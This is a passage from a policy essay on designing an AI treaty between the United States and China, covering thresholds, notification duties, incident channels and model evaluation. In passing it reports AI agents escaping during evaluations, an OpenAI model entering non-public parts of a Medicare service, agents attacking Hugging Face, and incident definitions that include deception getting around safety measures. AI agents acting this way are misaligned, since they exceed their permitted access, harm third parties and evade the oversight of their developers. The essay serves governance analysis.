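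OpenAI thus announced that its model had reached the highest level on the company's own scale, and released it within the week. Its policy allowed this, because the threshold governs safeguards and access. Crossing a treaty threshold would not necessarily halt development either. The wording of the August statement, "cannot rule out", puts the burden of doubt on the developer, as Miotti and Wasil recommend, and the statement gave the public more than three weeks' warning before the confirmation. A treaty could adopt that practice.

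Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, since a model may significantly help a capable team and still fall short of the threshold. But applying the threshold takes a lot of judgement, even though it sounds precise. A Chinese official could reasonably ask how far short the model fell, and would have to rely on Anthropic for the answer.

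In February 2026 Anthropic also rewrote the policy that contains its thresholds. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is the assurance problem again, with companies in place of states, because Anthropic will hold back only if that does not mean falling behind. Supporters of a treaty can argue that it would restore the condition for restraint by binding competitors as well. That seems partly right, but a government that thought it was losing its lead could still interpret its obligations loosely, much as a company can rewrite its policy.

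### What experts thought of the alternatives

Specialists give some support to using compute to select models for evaluation and capability to decide whether they cross the line, though support for the compute step is weaker than one might expect. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people to take part in the autumn of 2024, and 166 did. Most of those invited belonged to the expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All the questions were optional, and only about 115 people answered the last ones.

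In the survey, a red line meant a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards, while a capability threshold took safeguards into account. The table gives average ratings.

| Statement | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some thresholds should be of this type | 0.28 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| After a crossing, the company should notify the government | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
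| After a crossing, it should notify an independent public body | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| After a crossing, it should pause development | – | 0.83 (if it lacks adequate safeguards) | 1.27 |

Participants agreed fairly strongly (1.20) that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. They gave weaker support (0.68) to using compute to identify models for closer scrutiny, as the two-stage design does. Private-sector participants leaned slightly against this use (−0.17), while everyone else averaged 0.79. The statement that some thresholds should rest on compute divided the experts more than any other in the survey.

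Capability thresholds were more popular, but the same experts agreed, at 1.21, that the limits of existing tests make them hard to set and evaluate. They agreed most strongly, at 1.56, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, which is easier with compute thresholds.

The experts strongly favoured testing before release (1.46) and were less keen on testing during training (0.83) or before it (0.46). Release is the natural checkpoint for a company selling a product, but a state that develops a model in secret may never release it. An agreement aimed at covert breakout therefore has to rely on the earlier tests, which the experts rated lower.

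Schuett and colleagues advise caution with the results, partly because they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea. Other gaps matter more for the present argument. The statements were about companies reporting to their own governments or to a public body, and someone who supports that may well object to telling a rival power. About 60 per cent of those who gave a location were in the United States, Britain or France, so the averages are very weak evidence of opinion in China. The survey also predates every model discussed in the previous part.

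### A fixed line or graded levels

At least one prominent Chinese analyst doubts that fixed lines are the right approach. Liu Chong directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Choi's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report that draws on the South China Morning Post, describes the proposal he made at the end of September 2026, days after the summit in Washington. Liu thinks AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He would replace abstract red lines with a system that reassesses the risks as they change and adjusts the level of response to match. The two countries would first agree on a common language for risk, and neither would have to share its core technology or model parameters.

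This is not necessarily hostility to arms control. A Liu Chong at the same institute, apparently the same man, specialises in arms control, and wrote in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* (2024) that China and the United States should still be able to build the kind of framework Moscow and Washington built during the Cold War.

To establish Liu's common language, the two governments would have to agree on how much autonomy in an AI system is dangerous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a growing risk should slow or stop training. These are all questions about where to draw a line. A graded system has more lines than a single threshold, and it is flexible only because the parties can move them. The question about training is becoming practical. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a review of recent Chinese statements, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that the Chinese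 developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", although the article did not call for slowing down. Under Liu's scheme, the two governments would have to agree on how much of its own training a model may run before anyone responds.

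He has a point about vocabulary. Li Yan, who heads technology and cybersecurity research at the same institute, also writes of red lines, but in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* she means limits on how fiercely the two countries compete. An American negotiator would probably take the phrase to mean a limit on what models can do. Even the planned incident channel requires a shared definition. Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two governments must agree on a threshold for alerting each other.

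Graded levels would make disputes over a few points matter less. Suppose the states in the earlier example replaced the single pass mark on the short test with a scale. Below 40 the state has no duty. From 40 to 59 it shares the scores, from 60 to 79 it arranges the full trial, and from 80 upwards training stops until the trial is over. The model in that example scored 56, so the other states would see its results but could not yet demand a trial. With a single line at 50, a developer could escape every further duty by lowering a score of 52 by a few points. On the scale, doing so would gain nothing, and lowering a 61 to just below 60 would avoid the full trial but not the duty to share scores. Governments would also get used to exchanging results before anything alarming had happened.

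The scale also ages better, because a technical body can move the bands without reopening the whole agreement if models improve and the questions become too easy. Fixed red lines have already aged badly. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. One was that no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A model at OpenAI's Critical level very likely can. If so, a developer took about two and a half years to cross the line and put the model on sale with safeguards, and the scientists' statement obliged no government to respond.

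A fixed line is much better for establishing a breach than risk bands that are frequently reassessed. A state accused of putting its model in the wrong band can reply that the risk assessment has changed, or that its own experts read the answers differently, and the dispute could last months. It could also block any revision it disliked. Frequent reassessment is useful if the parties broadly trust each other, but without that trust it gives them opportunities to stall.

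The two approaches can work together if they govern different steps. The states could fix the compute threshold that triggers declaration and testing, revise it on a set schedule, and vary only the consequences according to the test results. A government that hid the imagined model would then have failed to declare a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the threshold was 10²⁵. Its accusers could argue this using evidence about chips, electricity use and dates, without first agreeing on how dangerous the model was.

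## The duty to notify: who tells whom, what and when

General international law already obliges states to warn each other of some dangers, even if they have signed no treaty on the subject. These obligations cover part of what a notification duty for AI would need.

### Warning and assessment in existing law

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should therefore have warned the approaching ships. It did not find that Albania had laid the mines itself. The court relied partly on the principle that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

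The *Pulp Mills* case of 2010 concerned two planned pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. A 1975 treaty obliges both states to tell a joint commission about works that might affect the river, but Uruguay authorised the mills before doing so. The ICJ held that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify, even though Argentina had not proved that the one working mill polluted the river. The court also said that general international law now requires an impact assessment before industrial activity that may do significant harm across a border. In a 2015 judgment on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it added that a state whose assessment confirms such a risk must notify and consult its neighbour if that is necessary to decide how to prevent the harm.

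The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had set out much the same sequence in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. A state assesses a hazardous activity, notifies the states likely to be affected, sends them the technical information, and waits up to six months for a reply before authorising the activity. The articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, so they suit the worst AI risks. They also let a state withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith. The articles are not a treaty, but parts of them reflect customary law, which arises from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it.

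These rules apply more easily to an escaped AI agent than to a powerful model that has done nothing. A government that knows an agent on its territory is attacking a foreign hospital is in a position much like Albania's, because it knows of a particular danger and a warning could prevent harm. Lawyers could still disagree, because in 2015 a UN group of government experts listed the duty of states not to let their territory be used for harmful cyber operations among voluntary norms, and several governments have hesitated to call it binding.

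A model in a locked data centre is more like a stock of mines in a depot, and general international law has never required states to report the weapons they hold. The Commission's articles also apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", and a training run has few physical consequences beyond heat and electricity use. The damage would come later, from what a user or an agent did with the model.

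Lawyers could also cite the ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to *Climate Justice after the ICJ* (E-International Relations, 2025), the judges said that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their jurisdiction from causing significant climate harm, which in practice means regulating private companies. The same reasoning might extend to AI developers. But advisory opinions do not bind particular states, and this one drew on decades of environmental treaties that have no counterpart in AI.

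El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA* cites an open letter of September 2026 in which Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for incident reporting and independent verification of what AI systems can do. Such appeals are weak evidence that customary international law on AI is starting to form, because custom depends on how governments behave, and no government is known to report its developers' capabilities to its rivals.

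### What a treaty has to add

Two days after Türk's letter, the international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. New law seems necessary, because a government that wanted to obey the existing duties would not know which models they covered, whom to tell, how soon, or what it could withhold. A treaty has to settle these questions in advance and say whether it covers military projects.

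ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation in Geneva, proposes a narrow set of binding rules that would cover loss of control and misuse in biological, cyber or military attacks, but not the rest of AI policy. The rules would apply only to systems above a threshold that combines compute and capability. The model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system and left most other banking rules to each country.

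Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes that a crisis could lead governments to accept such a core. The paper recommends drafting treaty frameworks with agreed red lines beforehand, so that governments have a text ready when they suddenly want one. It also recommends giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crises. A treaty written around the latest disaster may not cover the next kind, but states came to accept a duty to report nuclear accidents in much the same way.

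### Notice before training, at the threshold and after an incident

An agreement could require notice before a large training run, when a model reaches a threshold, or after something has gone wrong. A notice before training mainly gives other people time to prepare. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could disclose at that stage:

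- the start and end dates and the expected FLOP;
- a description of the training data, including any biological sequences;
- the expected capability level, and whether it comes near a risk threshold;
- the location, owner, power source and computing power of the data centre;
- the security measures, and how the company will watch for surprises during training;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

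Several of these items can be checked against each other. Belfield points out that dates, compute, data size and expected capability should be in proportion, and that a mismatch would prompt questions. The hypothetical model described earlier needs 20,000 H100 chips for 52 days, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a government declared those chips and dates but only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three-quarters of the chips' computation would be unexplained. A false declaration could still be consistent, but whoever wrote it would have to falsify several figures together.

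Belfield separates information for the public from information for "trusted actors" such as a company's home government. For example, a company could tell the public that its security meets its commitments, but tell only its government how it protects the model's weights. He is less worried about revealing where a training run takes place, because he argues that a gigawatt data centre makes economic sense only for frontier training and that its power supply is often visible to satellites.

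A treaty would add foreign governments to the recipients, and the security measures are partly meant to keep out their spies. The notice sent abroad should therefore contain less detail than the domestic one. Dates, compute, location, expected capability and the testing plan would be enough to trigger the later duties. The notice could leave out the composition of the training data, the training methods and the details of security, except for a warning if the data included material such as pathogen genomes.

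When a model reaches a threshold, the notice to other states has to specify which threshold was reached, which test showed this and on what date, whether training has stopped, and who has access to the model. Deciding when the duty begins is difficult. In the earlier example, the short test indicated danger four weeks into training, but the full trial did not confirm it until about nine weeks after training had ended. If the duty began only after confirmation, other governments would lose the most useful weeks. It should therefore begin with reasonable suspicion, the stage at which OpenAI gave its first public warning about Astra.

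Some test results are dangerous to share. If a model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, the intelligence service of any government that received a list of them could use it to break in. A body of technical specialists could receive the score and the method under strict secrecy, and tell all governments only that the model had reached the threshold and that an evaluation was due. The owners of the software would learn of the flaws separately.

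After an incident, the harmed state needs to be told first, and directly. In the Australian case mentioned earlier, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service in June 2026 during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In a case like this, a useful first message would identify the affected system, the times of access and how the owner could recognise the agent's traffic. It would also state whether the agent was still running and that nobody had ordered the intrusion. The flaw the agent used should stay secret until the owner has repaired it.

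GCSP's proposed definition of a reportable incident covers failed biological safeguards, deception that gets around safety measures, and significant loss of control, as well as theft and cyberattack. Its reporting window of about 72 hours cannot start until someone knows what happened. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the platform disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A 72-hour limit counted from that discovery would have expired ten days after the attack ended.

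### Tiered duties in the Vienna Document

Armed forces in Europe have long had duties that grow with the size of a military activity. The Vienna Document is a set of confidence-building measures for states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Its current version took effect on 1 December 2011. The OSCE treats the document's commitments as politically binding, meaning that states have promised to follow them but have not signed a treaty.

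A state that plans a land exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks must notify all the others at least 42 days ahead, giving the exercise's purpose, dates, area and forces. At 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, it must also invite observers. Artillery and armoured vehicles have their own thresholds.

Amphibious landings and parachute assaults have much lower thresholds, 3,000 troops for notice and 3,500 for observers, presumably because they are better suited to surprise attack. Biden's rescinded order similarly set a lower reporting threshold for AI models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general one.

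Duties to notify other states of military exercises began as a voluntary measure. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states gave 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the notice period to 42 days and made observation mandatory. The Soviet Union's acceptance of on-site inspection late that summer made the agreement possible. The threshold fell to 9,000 troops in 1992. A duty to notify other states of large training runs could grow in the same way, starting with a high threshold and requiring little detail.

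Most participating states followed the rules for years, but Russia found ways around them. Exercises held without warning to the troops involved are exempt from advance notice, and in February 2014 Russia held such an exercise with about 150,000 troops as its forces moved on Crimea. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, just below the number that would have required them to invite observers, while Western officials estimated several times that number. The dispute was partly over whether simultaneous exercises counted as one.

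AI developers could split activities too. Three training runs of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but if each run continued from the previous run's last checkpoint, the final model would have received 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The agreement would have to count all the computation that went into a model, including any that another company supplied. An exemption for urgent government projects would be as risky as the one for surprise exercises.

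According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, forty-three states declared after a ministerial meeting in December 2020 that they wanted to update the document, but Russia would not agree. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia about the forces near Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours and invaded less than two weeks later. The rules did not restrain Russia, but its failure to reply was a warning.

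### Nuclear accidents and epidemics

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government acknowledged an accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout that day. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September, and it came into force in October. Chatham House hopes for this kind of speed, but governments were agreeing to a narrow duty. The convention requires a state to report an accident "forthwith" if radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety abroad. States do not have to report that a reactor is dangerous before an accident happens, and they can choose whether to report nuclear weapons accidents.

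The state notifies the International Atomic Energy Agency and the states that may be harmed. It reports the time, place and nature of the accident at once, and the likely cause, weather data and forecasts later. It may mark information as confidential. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, most probably to the Mayak nuclear plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state reported a release. The amounts were harmless outside the region, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone. Such arguments are easy to make when the duty begins only if the notifying state expects harm abroad.

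The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 after China was slow to report the SARS epidemic, are more exact. A health ministry assesses an outbreak against four criteria: whether it is serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, and likely to lead to restrictions on travel and trade. If the outbreak meets at least two, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. Four diseases, including smallpox, always require notice. The WHO may also act on reports from other sources and ask the state to confirm them.

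That last power mattered on 31 December 2019, when the WHO's office in China learned of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website. It asked the authorities for information the next day and received it on 3 January. Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that reports. Within days of South Africa reporting the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries had restricted travel from the region. Governments are likely to remember that when they next have something to report, so an AI agreement might have to promise that nobody will respond to an honest notice with measures such as new chip controls.

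GCSP says its 72-hour window matches practice in fields such as nuclear power and public health, but both fields require faster notice between governments. The 72 hours also cover only the company's report, and its government would then still have to decide whether to alert anyone abroad.

### What governments hear from their own companies

A state can pass on only what its developers tell it or what it finds out itself. Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would both need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two countries could agree on when to alert each other.

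The European Union and two American states have such duties, or soon will.

| Law | What developers report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model that has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Within two weeks |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with the most capable models | AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months |
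| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The EU rule comes closest to notice before training, because the two weeks start when a developer knows that a model will pass the threshold. But the AI Act covers models for the European market and exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53, the successor to the bill that California's governor vetoed, keeps that bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The imagined model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would therefore require notice to the EU but not to California. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

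California's reports on internal use are valuable for a treaty, since a developer may use a model for months without releasing it. But apart from certain kinds of deception by a model, the state's definition of an incident generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count. The state may forward reports to the federal government but does not have to. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the modest state bills, which follow what companies already do, became law while the most ambitious failed.

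Lee and Hedlin explain in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that the White House and six technology companies signed in September commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it doesn't require them to tell a regulator and sets no deadlines. The administration's new "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways for companies to report breaches and attacks, but it is not a regulator, and someone else would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

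China's government has much more power over its companies. Lee and Hedlin note that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, recently required safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. But the regulator shares oversight with the industry ministry, the science ministry, the state planning commission and other bodies. China has no central, specialised AI safety agency like the one in the US Commerce Department. An American official with an urgent warning might not know which office to call, and a Chinese official who received it might need several others to interpret it.

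Better domestic reporting would help a government that intends to comply, but it would do very little if the government runs the secret project itself, because the officials who received the company's report would be the ones hiding the project.

### The unfinished US-China channel

The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The incident channel rests on parallel statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), that each give it a single sentence. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the White House set no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information would pass through it.

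Seven weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes wrote that public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The Straits Times reported that the investor Stephen Wu had asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The two governments may have settled some of this privately.

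Triolo expects the channel to need its own technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes, and thinks it will last only if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. Sisson proposes that alerts about nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure go quickly to the two leaders. Until such a channel exists, there are few alternatives. According to an article in Just Security, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a round-the-clock contact network, but it is only for police cooperation between parties to the convention, and China is not a party.

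The two governments could copy the method of the health regulations without defining every possible incident. Officials might ask whether an agent has entered a system in the other country, whether it is still out of control, whether the system is critical infrastructure, and whether the other side could mistake the event for an attack. If the answer to at least two of these were yes, they would have to call the other government within 24 hours. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, the law professor Lee Jae-min (2026) writes that emergency safeguards of this kind may be the most that competing countries can agree on for now. That may well be right, and four questions are at least much easier to negotiate than a capability threshold.

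### Whether a notice helps the rival

If a notice shows rivals that they are behind, they may put more chips and money into catching up or try harder to steal the model. Belfield describes the commercial version of this worry, that competitors who learn a company's training dates will change their own plans to beat those dates. A government that expects this reaction has a reason not to give notice, especially when its lead is large.

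The objection is weaker than it looks for commercial models, because companies advertise their leads to win customers. After OpenAI's public statements about Astra, Beijing would have learned little from a confidential notice. The objection matters much more for models that a company keeps for its own research or that an intelligence service has built.

Secrecy can drive a race as well. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Washington expanded its own programme. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. Honest notices might have calmed that race if the Americans had believed them. But if notices were reliable, a government that sent none would reveal that it had not reached the threshold, which may make the weaker side as reluctant to take part as the stronger one.

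Confidential notice to a technical body like the one suggested above would keep a lead from becoming public. But each side would suspect, sometimes correctly, that the other's nationals on the body's staff were reporting to their own government. A declaration could also give compute in broad bands, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which are precise enough to trigger a test but reveal less about the developer's methods than an exact figure would.

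Delayed notice protects a lead for longer. A state could write its declaration at the start of training, add random characters so that nobody can guess the contents, and convert the file into a short code called a hash. It would send the other parties the code at once and the file 60 days later. Changing even one figure would produce a different code, so the other parties could detect any later edits. If every state sent a code each month, even with nothing to declare, the codes would not reveal who was training a model.

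The drawback is that other governments get no warning during those 60 days, and the imagined model would finish training in 52 days. Delayed notice is therefore better suited to details such as data and methods than to the fact that a run has begun or that a model has reached a threshold. Whatever form the notice takes, a lead can't stay hidden for long from the evaluators who arrive next, because they will learn far more from testing the model than from the notice.

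## The duty to evaluate: who tests the model and how far the result can be trusted

Evaluators have to run a model to judge it, and in the imagined trial they would do so for twelve weeks. The developer's government may consider the model one of its most valuable secrets, while other governments will want proof that the evaluators had the right model and tested it hard enough. An agreement therefore has to settle who the evaluators are, what they may see and what happens after they report.

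### Who does the testing

Developers know their own models best and could test them without giving anyone else access, but a rival government would have little reason to believe the results. Even outsiders in the same country have this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by researchers from universities, auditing groups and policy institutes, argues for third-party audits on the ground that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety claims.

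Auditors who depend on the companies for access are not fully independent either. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An expert panel has since recommended that California license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. An international body could do something similar by drawing evaluators from a list and letting each country reject a few names.

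National institutes can employ people with security clearances, who can compare a model's answers with secret weapons research. But an institute works for the government whose honesty is in question, and it may have little power within its own country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices that could contribute and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating cyber capabilities, but companies do not have to take part.

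The remaining options are the rival's experts or a common body, and arms control has used both. Uppsala University (2026) compares the two. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons instead relies on about a hundred international civil servants.

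Inspectors from a rival state have a strong incentive to test thoroughly, and their own government will believe their findings, but they are also the inspectors a developer would be most reluctant to give access to its model. Developers would more readily admit a common inspection body, but its findings may not satisfy a suspicious government. A mixed team is probably the best compromise, with the common body running the tests while the rival's experts observe and supply some of the questions.

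Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) that constraints can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". In the companion article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, 2026), they argue that mutual restraint is rational for the United States and China. The second claim depends on the first because an assurance problem requires trust. An audit can supply that trust only if both governments accept the auditor as independent.

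An alternative is to make access to the American market depend on testing. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes that a neutral body set standards for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors test every model against them before release. American hosting sites and cloud companies would have to refuse foreign open models that lacked a certificate. This could get Chinese developers to submit to testing without Beijing's agreement, but only if they wanted American users. It would miss models that governments built for their own use, because they would never apply for a certificate.

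### Access without giving the model away

Released models refuse many dangerous requests, so evaluators need a version without those safeguards. Otherwise their tests will mostly measure the safeguards rather than the model's capabilities. Evaluators also need to give the model good tools, and may need to train it a little further, because a determined user or someone who stole the model could do the same.

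The model's weights should stay in the developer's data centre. At two bytes per parameter, the imagined 400-billion-parameter model takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The evaluators would therefore work inside the data centre, on terminals with no outside connection. The developer would also want the evaluators' queries logged and limited, since anyone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train a cheaper imitation.

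The evaluators have to know that they are testing the declared model and not a weaker one. The hash described earlier can help them check. The state sends the other parties a hash of the weights file when it gives notice, and the evaluators compute it again just before loading the file. Both sides have to trust the computer that does this, which is hard to arrange. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on an internet forum, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust in decades of arms-control talks, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. One way around this is for the host to supply several identical machines. The visitors pick one at random for the test and take another home to pull apart.

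Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for visits. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that it used the right program and data, while revealing only the result. A developer might use them to prove how much compute its training records show. These proofs usually take far more computation than the calculation they check, so they are poorly suited to a test in which a large model works for hours on a simulated network.

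The questions also need protection, because a biological test written by government scientists may reveal what they know about pathogens, and a developer that sees the questions early can train the model on them. Each side could hand over half the questions in sealed form on the day of the test. Afterwards, the full transcripts would stay in the data centre under two locks, and only the score and the verdict would leave.

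Governments may balk at letting foreign experts use a model without safeguards, as an evaluation duty would require. The American government has restricted foreign access even to models with safeguards. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two such models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

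Testing is also dangerous, as the escapes of OpenAI's agents showed. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic's systems also reached other organisations' computers during evaluation, after a configuration error gave them internet access. An international evaluation that let an agent escape into a third country would be a very bad start for the agreement, so evaluators should have the power to inspect whether the test site is properly isolated before they begin.

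### From checkpoint to verdict

Article IV of the campaigners' draft treaty sets out a procedure for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:

1. Before training starts, the state sends the agency all the training code and an estimate of the total compute. It also gives agency staff supervised access to the training data, with safeguards against copying.
2. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run may go ahead. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, but the state can appeal against excessive delay.
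3. The agency approves a set of small changes that the developer may make during training, and the state reports any that it makes.
4. During the run the agency may monitor progress and ask for checkpoints, including the finished model.
5. If the agency sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause in that run, or in a whole class of runs, until it judges them safe.

Under this procedure, the agency receives the model itself, so anyone who broke into its computers could steal models from many countries at once. The draft requires robust security, and the risk is lower than with frontier models because the treaty bans almost all training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty that allowed frontier training would be much safer if models were tested at the developer's site.

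"Worrisome" is undefined, and the article allows appeals against delay but not against a pause. Such wide discretion suits the campaigners' aim of preventing superintelligence, but a government that expected to keep building frontier models would probably not accept it. It would want the agreement to specify in advance what each result leads to, such as tighter security, restricted access or a halt.

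Evaluators cannot make any of this happen by themselves. The FRONTIER Act, a stalled American bill, would embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, warning that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Governments would be even harder to influence. Keeping the tested checkpoint locked until the parties had accepted a verdict would help, because the developer's government would then gain nothing by prolonging the dispute. Rival governments might prolong it instead, so the lock would need an expiry date.

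### What national institutes have tested together

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and these have run at least three joint exercises. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could already download. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, calls the pilot a proof of concept. The next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

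The third exercise, published in July 2025, shifted to testing agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute says the aim is to build common best practices for testing agents.

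The institutes have practised running the same tests in different countries, which an evaluation duty would require. They have not had to rule on whether a model crossed a threshold that its owner wanted to stay under. The members are also on fairly good terms. The published list of participants in the third exercise includes neither China nor the United States, although the American institute helped lead the first.

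The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that national AI institutes work together to build the technical capacity for verification, and that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that many possible agreements could be verified without speculative new technology, though some would first need major investment.

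### How wrong a test can be

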